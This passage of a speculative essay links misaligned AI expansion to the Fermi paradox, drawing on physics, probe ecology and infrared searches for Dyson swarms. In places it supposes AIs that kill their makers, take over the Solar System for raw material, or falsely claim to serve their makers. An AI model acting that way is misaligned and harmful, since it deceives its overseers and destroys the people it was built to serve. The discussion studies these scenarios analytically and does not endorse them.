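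The AI would also have to defend its iron from rivals. Sandberg estimates that in about 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will have separated the clusters of galaxies permanently, so no invader could arrive from another cluster. A cautious AI might keep its guards and weapons until then, which is about seven times the present age of the universe. If the finished paperclips last for 10³⁰ years, the delay would shorten the time it has them by only one part in 10¹⁹. An AI that wanted its paperclips soon would start making them much earlier.

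In the final stage the AI would turn its factories, its weapons and most of its own computers into paperclips. It could not put them all in one heap, because they would weigh as much as 60 million Suns and collapse into a black hole. Even a heap the size of the Moon would crush the clips at its centre. The galaxy would end up as a vast number of small, drifting heaps.

### AIs that want to compute

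An AI might instead want to prove theorems, run simulations or calculate digits of pi. Erasing one bit of information produces at least

*kT* ln 2

joules of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum is Landauer's limit. In a room at 300 kelvin (27°C) it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In deep space, where the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, it is about 110 times less. A computer can in principle avoid the cost by never erasing anything, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears its memory.

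*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes an explanation for the silence based on this. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should therefore expand early, secure its resources and then do almost nothing until the universe is cold. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

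The factor of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. A computer's own waste heat would keep it warmer than the sky, and at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin it would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after every erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic for a computer spread over a supercluster of galaxies. It would run on about 10 billion watts, similar to a large power station today. Waiting would still be worthwhile at that temperature, with a gain of a factor of about 300 million.

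An aestivating civilization would leave machines on guard while it slept, perhaps to stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes. It could let the stars shine, since a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light. But about 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars ends up in black holes, and the sleepers might prevent this by adding dust to gas clouds so that smaller stars form. Their galaxy would then have unusually few bright blue stars. Sleepers who wanted to keep as much matter as possible in one connected region would have to pull galaxies together, which we would notice. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or don't mind losing contact with their distant parts.

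In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the reason for waiting. Erasing a bit moves its entropy, roughly its disorder, elsewhere. The aestivation argument assumes this entropy must go into the background radiation, but any system less disordered than its energy allows can absorb it.

For example, an ideal engine could power the erasure of bits by running on the temperature difference between two perfectly insulated blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. If each block takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree and the waste heat goes into the colder one, the engine will have powered about 5 × 10²⁵ erasures by the time both reach 250 kelvin. The temperature of the sky makes no difference, so waiting for the sky to cool gains nothing.

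The universe is still full of such differences between hot and cold. Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation has no reason to wait while there is still matter within reach that it doesn't control, or a difference within that matter that it hasn't used up. Even after that, it could enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box and use that as a new cold block. Stars it does not yet control waste their energy on empty space, which is a reason to hurry. The argument also applies to a paperclip maximiser, or anything else whose goals involve moving matter around, because friction uses up these differences much as errors in computing do.

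This seems to defeat the physical case for aestivation, although Bennett and colleagues admit that their model of the background radiation is crude. An AI could still lie dormant for some other reason, but we would need to explain why nearly all AIs had one. Most AIs that wanted computation would probably be collecting energy from stars now and running their computers somewhere cold, where heat causes fewer errors. Bennett and colleagues also remark that dark matter would be a good way to store most of the universe's mass without wasting it, but there is no evidence that anyone made it for that purpose.

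### Whether distant copies can keep one goal

Light takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a question sent from one edge to the other would take 200,000 years to bring back an answer. An AI spread over that distance cannot make its decisions in one place. It stays united only if every copy keeps the same goal without consulting the others.

Preventing accidental changes to the goal looks fairly easy. Suppose each stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance of damage per century, and at the end of each century every machine compares its copies and restores the version that most of them share. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same century is about three in a million. With 15 copies, it is about 6 × 10⁻²¹. If there were a machine at each of 100 billion stars for a billion years, we would expect about 3 trillion failures with three copies each, and probably none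 with 15. Wiley makes a similar point about ordinary computers. Their memory leaks charge and has to be refreshed many times a second, but they almost never make an undetected error.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a design fault or a deliberate attack could make them fail together. Error correction also protects only the wording of the goal, so two copies with identical instructions to make paperclips could still disagree, after 50,000 years of separate research, about whether a plastic clip counts.

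An AI could reduce the danger by settling as many questions as possible before launching anything. It could also have neighbouring systems watch each other. If they are 10 light years apart, news of a rebellion arrives after 10 years, and the neighbours can act long before the rest of the galaxy hears. But this would work only while most of the neighbours still agreed on what counted as a rebellion.

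### Selection for the fastest colonists

Some changes would help a colony spread. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who differ in what they want, act independently, and cannot enforce a claim to a system they haven't reached. Colonists who do whatever keeps them at the frontier will eventually occupy it, regardless of what the first colonists valued.

At the leading edge of the model, colonies grow quickly and then use almost all their resources to launch seeds. On average, only one seed from each colony survives to found another. Colonies do better by making their seeds tough, since a trillion ordinary seeds are worth no more than a million that are twice as good at surviving the hazards of space. Few colonists stay behind, and those who do want to catch up with the frontier, so they have no time for slow projects such as enclosing a star and leave most of its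 light unused. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the tree trunks.

A region that such a wave had crossed might look much like ours, with large amounts of unused gas and starlight and an occasional untouched system. But Hanson expects other traces: abandoned mines and launchers, a shortage of whatever resources allow the fastest growth, and a wall of activity far away where the frontier is now.

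Slower colonists could follow and use what the first wave had left. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin would have reached less than half of the first wave's volume if it moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed. This lag may leave large quiet regions between galaxies, but not within one. A wave at half the speed of light would cross our galaxy in 200,000 years and one at a twentieth of the speed of light in 2 million, so the galaxy would be quiet for less than 2 million years between the two.

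AIs may not meet the model's assumptions. Hanson (2008) later argued that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, since selection matters most when they do not. An AI that fixed its copies' goals before launch would leave little variation for selection to act on. Sandberg adds that long-range probes go through only a few generations, so selection has few chances to act on them. A faster variant also gains little within a galaxy, since one that spreads 1 per cent faster is only 1,000 light years ahead after 100,000 light years.

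Selection for speed would not necessarily eliminate the goal of making paperclips either. A probe could carry instructions to expand as fast as possible and make paperclips only when there was nowhere left to go. The extra instructions would take up a tiny part of its memory and hardly slow it down. An AI that wanted paperclips could therefore compete almost perfectly with one that wanted only to spread, as long as it waited to make them.

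### Probes that eat other probes

Copies that did change might start to treat the others as raw material. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators could make probes rare enough to explain the silence. He simulated 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy and linked them to their neighbours, so that both kinds of probe could travel between them. Around each star the populations follow equations that ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out travel, these are

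d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*,

where *R* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. Prey multiply at a rate *b* until they approach *K*, the number that the local material can support. The constants *a* and *c* set how quickly predators eat and multiply, and *m* is the rate at which they die.

With Forgan's standard values, the populations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Each star could support 20,000 prey without predators, so predation reduces the prey population by about 95 per cent, but every star still has more than 1,000 probes. In some of his other runs, the populations keep rising and falling. Forgan concludes that predators do not reduce the population enough to resolve the paradox.

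Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think even this overstates the effect. Unlike animal predators, predator probes could presumably survive without prey by mining asteroids. With this added to the equations, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and then multiply about as fast as the originals would have. The same could happen each time a new predator appeared.

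Chen and colleagues also warn against a safety feature that would make a probe stop gathering material once it no longer recognises its relatives as its own kind. Linking the two abilities makes it more likely that one fault will affect both and produce a predator that can live only on other probes. Such predators could hold the population down.

Nobody knows the real values of the constants, so these models can show only what kinds of outcome are possible. In most of them the galaxy still fills with machines. But if predators keep replacing their ancestors, there may eventually be no machine left with the founder's goal, whether that was paperclips or the welfare of its makers.

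### Borders, bargains and wars

AIs with different goals might meet because two civilisations had each lost control of one, or because the goals of copies of the same AI had diverged. If both AIs spread at the same speed, their starting times determine where they meet. Suppose they start 10,000 light years apart, each expands at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and one has a head start of 200,000 years. The older AI covers 2,000 light years before the younger one starts, so they meet 6,000 light years from where the older AI started and 4,000 from where the younger one did. The border between them curves around the younger AI's territory.

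Sandberg and colleagues expect two such powers to be evenly matched where they meet, because both have reached the same physical limits and can bring similar resources to the border. They could fight, leave the border in place or, if their goals were compatible, join together.

Two AIs with different goals would often both do better by bargaining than by fighting. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, a war would destroy a fifth of everything they own, and the stronger AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest. By fighting, the stronger can expect 56 per cent of the original total and the weaker 24 per cent. Any division that gives the stronger between 56 and 76 per cent is better for both. They may still fail to agree if each thinks it is more likely to win, or if neither can check whether the other is keeping its promises in star systems thousands of light years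 away.

The threat to destroy disputed resources could also prevent war. A defender about to lose a star system would lose nothing more by ruining it, and the attacker would have spent resources on an invasion and gained nothing. This threat would deter an AI that wanted only resources, but not one that wanted its rival to have less, for example because the rival planned to create a great deal of suffering.

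80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggests that whether civilisations coexist peacefully in separate territories or fight endlessly probably depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Defenders already have their weapons in place, while an attacker has to transport everything over enormous distances. But an attacker with a large territory can bring in forces from across it and concentrate them on one system. Between galaxies, the difficulty of transport probably favours the defender. Within one galaxy it is harder to say who has the advantage, especially if the attacker is a neighbouring copy of the defender and knows its design.

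A peaceful border might be visible from outside only as a difference in how the AIs on either side used their stars. A war in which both sides burned whole planets for energy should be much easier to see, at least while it lasted.

### A full galaxy that is easy to miss

Some authors think AIs could already be everywhere without our noticing. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, uses two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for AIs, and runs them many times with random values. He assumes that building an AI able to communicate between stars is an additional hurdle, but that AIs usually last longer, with a median lifetime in his main case of a million years, compared with 1,000 years for biological civilisations.

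| Assumptions | AI dominates the galaxy | Biology dominates | Neither is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Biological civilisations last as long as AIs | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| AIs last 100 million years (median) | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |
| Life rarely begins | about 3.5% | about 1.5% | about 95% |

The dominance of AI is partly an assumption. De Visscher expects AIs to spread faster than biological civilisations, so he counts the galaxy as dominated by AI whenever a run produces more than one AI, however many biological civilisations it also produces. In the main case the two are about equally common, with medians of 0.68 AIs and 0.46 biological civilisations.

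The last row matters more. In the other three rows, De Visscher allows much less uncertainty about the origin of life than Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did, arguing that nobody could test theories in which life is so rare that it needs a universe far larger than the one we can see. This is a practical reason to leave such theories out, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

To explain the silence, he suggests that an AI would see us as neither a threat nor a resource, and would avoid detectable signals because they waste energy. It would spread itself thinly so that no single place stood out. When two AIs met, they would merge to gain each other's intelligence, and no rogue AI would be left to reveal the others. This explanation does not come from the simulations. AIs may well want to share knowledge, but merging would require them to agree on a goal. An AI that wanted paperclips would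 merge with one that wanted staples only if it expected to get more paperclips that way.

The transcension hypothesis of John Smart, which Ivliev summarises, holds that advanced civilisations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation, instead of spreading out. The galaxy might then contain many powerful minds, each in a small space. Ivliev replies that a civilisation could do most of its computing in one place and still send backups elsewhere. In his formula, backups are worth having when

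*pV* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything at home, *V* is the value of what the backups would save, and *c* is the share of the civilisation's energy they would use.

At Ivliev's figure of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules per probe, a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts could launch one a year with about one part in 7 billion of its energy. If the backups would save everything it valued, even a one in a billion chance of disaster would justify using that much energy. The machinery would take further resources, and the formula ignores the danger that a probe might return as a rival.

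Ivliev's quiet machines would take about 10 million years to cross the galaxy at 1 per cent of the speed of light. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. The civilisation could limit this growth and keep the ability to shut down any probe. The probes would be dormant most of the time and rarely communicate. A billion of them, at 10 kilograms each, would weigh about as much as one asteroid 200 metres across.

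This is a coherent picture of an occupied galaxy that we could easily miss. Ivliev does not think we live in one. His calculations show how little a quiet AI would need, but not that it would stop there with so much more matter and energy available.

### Would every AI leave the Solar System alone?

De Visscher is probably right that an AI would have little use for us, but it might have a use for the Earth. The Earth's iron would make about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, and the Sun's about 2 × 10³⁰. An AI that controlled the galaxy could leave the Solar System alone and give up only one star in 100 billion, so even a slight interest in watching life develop might be enough to save us. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no such interest, and would want the Sun's iron too.

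Whether we would be left alone depends heavily on how many AIs could make that decision. If a thousand could reach us independently and each had a 99 per cent chance of leaving us alone, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 23,000. If a single AI held our part of the galaxy and kept the others out, only its decision would matter. The quiet galaxy is therefore most plausible with one owner, or with AIs that enforce each other's reserves. Either arrangement must have lasted for much of the Earth's history, and the copy nearest to us must have kept to it without drifting.

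Because of the observer selection effect, we can infer little from our survival about how many systems such AIs spare. But as Hanson argued about nature reserves, we would notice heavy settlement of the stars around a protected Earth, so the AI would have to use those stars very lightly too.

### Aligned or misaligned

Aligned and misaligned AIs need much the same probes, energy collectors and defences while they expand, so we could not tell them apart from a distance. Their probes might differ by only a few lines of instructions.

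A galaxy held by unaligned AI might later come to look different from one where the AI's makers survived. Living bodies need warmth, so large structures at around room temperature would be weak evidence that someone lived in them. A galaxy full of small heaps of iron would be quite good evidence that something had gone wrong, unless the AI's makers had wanted that. But if the makers had become software, they might prefer the same cold computers as an AI that had killed its makers.

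How an AI treated us would not tell us whether it was aligned with its makers either. An aligned AI can still take the Solar System if its makers want it to. A misaligned one might spare us because its training had left it with a rule against harming living worlds. Even if we could talk to it, it might claim to serve its makers whether or not it did. We would need to know whether they were still alive and could still change its plans, and we could not learn that by observing its light.

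## What searches for large-scale alien engineering have found

Machines that run on starlight have to release the energy afterwards as heat. Astronomers could detect an AI's use of the stars from this heat, but they could not tell whom the AI serves. They have looked for such heat around millions of stars and in about 100,000 galaxies and have found no convincing case.

### Why machines that use starlight glow

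Machines turn the energy they use into heat, whether they are computers running calculations or paperclip factories melting and bending iron. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) starts from the principle that a civilisation in a steady state must dispose of energy as fast as it takes it in. This holds whatever the civilisation wants, so astronomers can search for an AI's waste heat without assuming anything about its goal except that pursuing it takes a lot of energy.

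In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for large-scale alien engineering. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the "Dyson sphere" he had in mind was a swarm of collectors orbiting a star rather than the solid shell people often picture, since a solid shell would be very unstable.

Suppose a swarm catches all of the Sun's light at Earth's distance and radiates it outwards. The power going in must equal the power coming out:

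*L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴.

Here *L* is the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, *R* is 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The temperature *T* is then about 390 kelvin, a little hotter than boiling water. An object this hot shines most strongly at a wavelength near 7 micrometres, about ten times that of the reddest light we can see. The Sun would be invisible to our eyes, but an infrared telescope would show a source as powerful as before.

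An AI could make its heat harder to find by building farther out, where the swarm would be colder. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is also lower at colder temperatures, but halving the temperature would take 16 times the radiator area. At one gram per square metre, radiators for the Sun's entire output would weigh about a third as much as the largest asteroid at 390 kelvin, almost as much as the Moon at 100 kelvin, and more than Saturn at 10 kelvin. *Slysh haloes* (2026) therefore predicts fairly warm swarms if building material is scarce, and much colder ones, shining at wavelengths just under a millimetre, if the total supply of energy over cosmic time matters more.

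The balance has some loopholes. The G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) writes it as

α + ε = γ + ν.

The starlight collected (α) plus energy from other sources (ε) equals waste heat (γ) plus energy disposed of in other ways (ν), all as shares of the available starlight. An AI that put its energy into narrow beams or fast probes would have a large ν and a small γ. Searches usually assume that ε and ν are zero, which makes waste heat equal to the starlight collected.

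### Galaxies that are too bright in the infrared

In 1999 James Annis looked for galaxies that were dimmer than expected, which could mean that alien structures were blocking their starlight. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed is a good guide to its expected brightness, and elliptical galaxies follow a similar rule. None of the 163 galaxies he checked was missing more than 75 per cent of its light. The sample was small, but the method works whatever the temperature of the structures, because it depends on missing starlight and not on heat.

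The G-HAT team used WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometres. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, started with about 200,000 sources that looked larger than a point. They removed stars, nebulae and camera artefacts, partly by inspecting 75,846 images by eye. They then calculated how much waste heat an ordinary elliptical galaxy would need to emit to match the colours of each remaining source. They estimated that the survey would have detected strong waste heat from any of about 100,000 galaxies.

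Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy with more than 85 per cent of its starlight emerging as heat. In fifty galaxies, more than half of the starlight may emerge this way, but they presume that the cause is natural. Dust between the stars also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, and galaxies that are forming many stars have a lot of warm dust.

Michael Garrett, who later argued that AI ends civilisations early, examined 93 of the least-studied candidate galaxies in 2015. Galaxies that form many stars are bright at both infrared and radio wavelengths, because massive young stars heat the dust and then explode, which leads to radio emission. There is no reason to expect the same pattern from a swarm of collectors. The candidates largely followed it, so Garrett concluded that natural processes explain the great majority of them.

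### The limits in 2026

To find smaller amounts of heat, astronomers have to work out how much infrared light each galaxy should produce naturally. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) did this for 129 nearby galaxies, using their brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. It modelled the stars, the dust and the glow around any central black hole, then tested whether adding a swarm improved the fit. No galaxy's fit improved enough to justify the extra complexity.

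Curtis and colleagues also added simulated swarms at 300 kelvin to the data to test their method. In elliptical galaxies, which mostly have old stars and little dust, the method detected half of the swarms that used 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In spirals like ours, swarms had to use about 20 per cent for half of them to be detected. From these tests, Curtis and colleagues calculate with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of such galaxies host swarms using 25 per cent of the starlight. For swarms using 5 per cent, the limit is weaker, at 14.6 per cent.

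The results are weakest for galaxies with a dusty, active black hole at the centre, because its smooth infrared glow looks much like a swarm's. In some of these galaxies, a swarm could be using half of the starlight or more without contradicting the data.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) report what looks like a far stronger limit in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*. They treated all the light from 19,617 galaxies in the two longest WISE bands as possible waste heat. This set an upper limit on each galaxy's waste heat, typically about 2 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They conclude that at most about one galaxy in 6,200 could host a 300-kelvin swarm using 21 per cent of that starlight.

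The maximum for each galaxy is useful, but the conclusion about one in 6,200 does not follow. Huang and colleagues counted only the galaxies whose maximum fell below the 21 per cent threshold and treated them as a sample with no detections, but any galaxy with that much waste heat would have been excluded from the count. About 5 per cent of their galaxies, nearly 1,000, lie above the threshold. Most are probably just dusty, but the method can't confirm that. Curtis and colleagues add that the search removed galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, and a heavily used galaxy would have the same colours.

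Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki for galaxies completely enclosed by radiators just above the temperature of deep space. He found none in Planck satellite data covering about three million galaxies.

### Which galaxy-wide AIs this excludes

| What the AI does with its galaxy | What the searches imply |
|---|---|
| Runs on nearly all the starlight, with radiators at 100 to 600 kelvin | No case above 85% in about 100,000 galaxies |
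| Runs on a quarter of it, with radiators at 300 kelvin | Fewer than 2.6% of galaxies like the 129 |
| Encloses the whole galaxy in radiators just above the temperature of space | No case in about 3 million galaxies |
| Runs on part of the starlight, with radiators below 100 kelvin | Very little, unless it hides more than three quarters of the light |
| Races through and leaves most of the light unused, as in Hanson's model | Nothing |
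| Lies dormant or keeps only small probes | Nothing |

A paperclip maximiser in the long stage of building up its industry would belong in the first row, as would most AIs that want as much computation as possible and are short of building material. Once it had taken its stars apart and shut down, its galaxy would emit no starlight and little heat, and would probably be missing from the catalogues. Astronomers might detect it earlier, while it was lifting the gas off its stars, because some of the energy used would escape as heat.

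These searches also largely avoid the observer selection effect that makes our own intact galaxy weak evidence, because we could have evolved here whatever happened in a distant galaxy, as long as its machines had not reached us.

Suppose each of the 100,000 galaxies in the WISE survey had produced 100 successor AIs long enough ago for us to see the results. None of these 10 million AIs captured more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight, so we could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10 million AIs do so. With only our own galaxy as evidence, and ignoring the selection effect, the limit would be about 3 in 100. But if fewer than one successor AI arose per 100,000 galaxies, the survey would probably find nothing even if every AI expanded. We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether AIs hold back or hardly ever arise.

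Searches could miss a small share of AIs because they began expanding too recently. The typical galaxy in the sample used by Huang and colleagues is about 270 million light years away, so we see it as it was 270 million years ago. If AIs' starting dates were spread evenly over the past five billion years, this delay would hide about one in twenty of them. An AI would also need time to become noticeable, but much less than 270 million years. It would take about 110,000 years to reach a twentieth of the disc of a galaxy the size of ours if it spread at a tenth of the speed of light.

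### Seven strange stars

An AI that never left its home system could still surround its star with solar collectors, so searches for single Dyson spheres also test that version of the AI explanation. Earlier surveys, which Griffith and colleagues summarise, found no nearly complete spheres among several hundred stars within about 80 light years.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, combined WISE data with measurements of visible and near-infrared light for about five million stars (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024). The team looked for stars that were unexpectedly bright in the infrared, at 12 and 22 micrometres, and rejected those that seemed young, because young stars often have dusty discs. Seven candidates remained, all small red stars between about 470 and 900 light years away. The Dyson swarms that best fit the data would be at 100 to 275 kelvin and would capture 7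 to 17 per cent of each star's light.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, estimated the masses, sizes and compositions of the seven stars and found nothing unusual. They also took spectra of some of the stars and found no sign that these were young enough to explain a disc.

Other astronomers suspected that the infrared light came from galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and about twice that at 22 micrometres, so a star and a distant galaxy can easily appear as one source. Tongtian Ren and colleagues found radio emission close to several of the candidates, which is rare for such stars but common for galaxies with active black holes. They later found that the visible and infrared light come from different positions for most of the seven candidates.

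In 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them, candidates D and E. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A swarm at that distance would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small for Webb to distinguish from its star. At 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2 per cent of the light from candidate D and 10 per cent from candidate E. Nothing suggests that either star has any extra infrared light of its own.

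The original search had considered this risk but underestimated it. Suazo and colleagues put the chance of a suitably red galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. The same chance applied to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other checks would have ruled out many of these alignments, but they consider it entirely possible that background galaxies explain all seven candidates.

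Even if they do, we learn little about AIs that stay in their home systems. If our galaxy has produced 100 successor AIs among its 100 billion stars, the chance that a random sample of five million stars includes one is about 0.5 per cent. We should expect to find one only if there were about 20,000 of them, each with a swarm large and warm enough for WISE to detect.

An AI might also use far less power than a Dyson sphere provides. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers machines that draw energy from a star's rotation. Taking half of that energy over a billion years would provide about 10¹⁸ watts, roughly 100 million times less than a full Dyson sphere, and WISE could not detect the heat. Astronomers could instead look for stars that spin too slowly for their age. A first search of stars observed by the Kepler telescope found two candidates, but both have other sources near them in the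 sky, and sharper images are needed to show whether those sources are connected to the candidates.

### Artefacts in the Solar System

Heat surveys cannot detect quiet probes like Ivliev's, so the best place to look for them is the Solar System, very little of which has been properly searched. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) reports that spacecraft have not photographed most of the Solar System's surfaces in enough detail to rule out artefacts. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, it is unsurprising that nobody has found probes 1 to 10 metres long in such a large volume. At the same distance, a 10-metre probe reflects about 10,000 times less sunlight than an equally reflective asteroid a kilometre across.

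Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on this:

- Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, suggest looking for glints in photographs from before 1957, when there were no human satellites to cause them. They also recommend watching Earth's shadow, where satellites cannot reflect direct sunlight.
- *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes sifting lunar soil for microscopic debris from other civilisations, since grains of that size can survive the journey between stars and the Moon has been collecting them for billions of years.
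- *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* expects any discovery to come as a side effect of mining the Moon and asteroids, where unusual isotopes might reveal old nuclear reactors. Oil geologists found the Chicxulub crater in Mexico decades before anyone linked it to the extinction of the dinosaurs.

The more artefacts there should be, the more significant it is that we have found none. Suppose we have had a 1 per cent chance of noticing any one probe. If only one were in the Solar System, the chance of having found nothing would be 99 per cent. With 100 probes, Wiley's lowest estimate, it would be 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it would be about 1 in 23,000. Ivliev's argument that quiet industry probably never arose within reach of us therefore gives good reason to doubt that the Solar System is crowded with machines, but hardly any reason to doubt that it contains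 a single dormant probe.

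## Whether such a galaxy would contain anything of value

Astronomers who detected an AI's solar collectors could not tell from them whether anything there was conscious. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much that would matter, and three imagined galaxies help to show why. In the first, an AI with no experiences turns everything into paperclips. In the second, the same AI does this using countless worker programs that can feel. In the third, a civilisation of AIs explores, learns and cooperates, but does not care about the people who built it.

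An AI that killed its makers would have done something terrible, whatever it built afterwards, but that doesn't settle how much value the rest of the galaxy would have.

### The case that almost everything is lost

Yudkowsky argues in Read the Sequences' *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing just one can sometimes ruin the whole. He gives three examples:

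- A mind with all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that wanted our favourite feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that valued everything we do except experience itself might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

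The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten, and an AI provides nine perfectly and the tenth not at all. The future is then 90 per cent as good as it could be if we add the parts up, but worth nothing if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's examples suggest something close to multiplying, at least for some parts. A powerful AI would also tend to leave out the tenth part entirely, because any matter it used for that part would leave less for the other nine.

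A common reply is that this view is parochial, and that strange beings could find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky agrees that they could, and says we would get a galaxy like that if things went right, but he does not think we would get it by accident. Our taste for variety and strangeness is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser without it has no reason to produce a wonderful alien world.

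The argument may prove too much. People's values also differ from one another, and if any small difference were enough to make a galaxy worthless, we should fear a galaxy run by other people almost as much as one full of paperclips. The argument also has the odd implication that aliens who kept perfect control of their AI might still fill their galaxy with things we would find worthless, unless evolution had given them values much like ours.

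In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a similarly bleak future that arises without any faulty goal. He imagines human minds that run as software and outsource tasks to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decision-making. More efficient competitors drive out the minds that insist on doing these tasks themselves. Eventually only modules and networks of modules may remain, some far cleverer than anything alive today but none conscious.

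Bostrom calls a society of machines without conscious minds "uninhabited" because it could be immensely rich and have nobody to benefit from its wealth. Its machines would be like companies, which we value only for what they do for people. He thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one in a brain.

Play and art might survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts we can count on this. Software that copies itself has no mate to attract, and an auditor could confirm its abilities more easily by inspecting it. Some forms of showing off also have little value in themselves, such as ceremonies in which chiefs compete by destroying their own wealth.

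This path to an empty galaxy requires competition. A single AI that had fixed its copies' goals before they spread could keep conscious minds, however inefficient, if its goals called for them. The paperclip maximiser's goal would not, so its galaxy would have no conscious inhabitants unless conscious minds happened to make good workers.

### Successors with better lives than ours

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should one day replace ourselves on purpose:

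1. We will be able to build minds with consciousness, emotions, friendships, creativity and anything else that matters morally.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy.
3. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to ourselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are.
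4. The energy, land and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

The decent thing would then be to let humanity die out in comfort and leave the Earth to our creations. Shiller rules out force and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last.

He supports the third step with a comparison. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own gain, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. If we can have a reason not to make the future worse in such cases, it is hard to see why we would not also have a reason to make it better.

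Shiller also answers the objection that our imperfections give life its depth. He argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could include whatever amount was best. He also considers the objection that human beings are valuable for the diversity they add, and replies that artificial minds could differ from each other far more than we do and that a few small human communities could remain. But he accepts that sceptics may take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

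For unaligned AI, the argument fails at the first two steps, because nobody has chosen these minds' traits to make them happy. But if Shiller is right, a life is not worth less for being artificial, so the curious AI civilisation could be better than ours if its members were conscious and their lives went well. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, adds that such offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we died. A galaxy of paperclips would not give our lives meaning in this way.

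### Handing the universe to strangers

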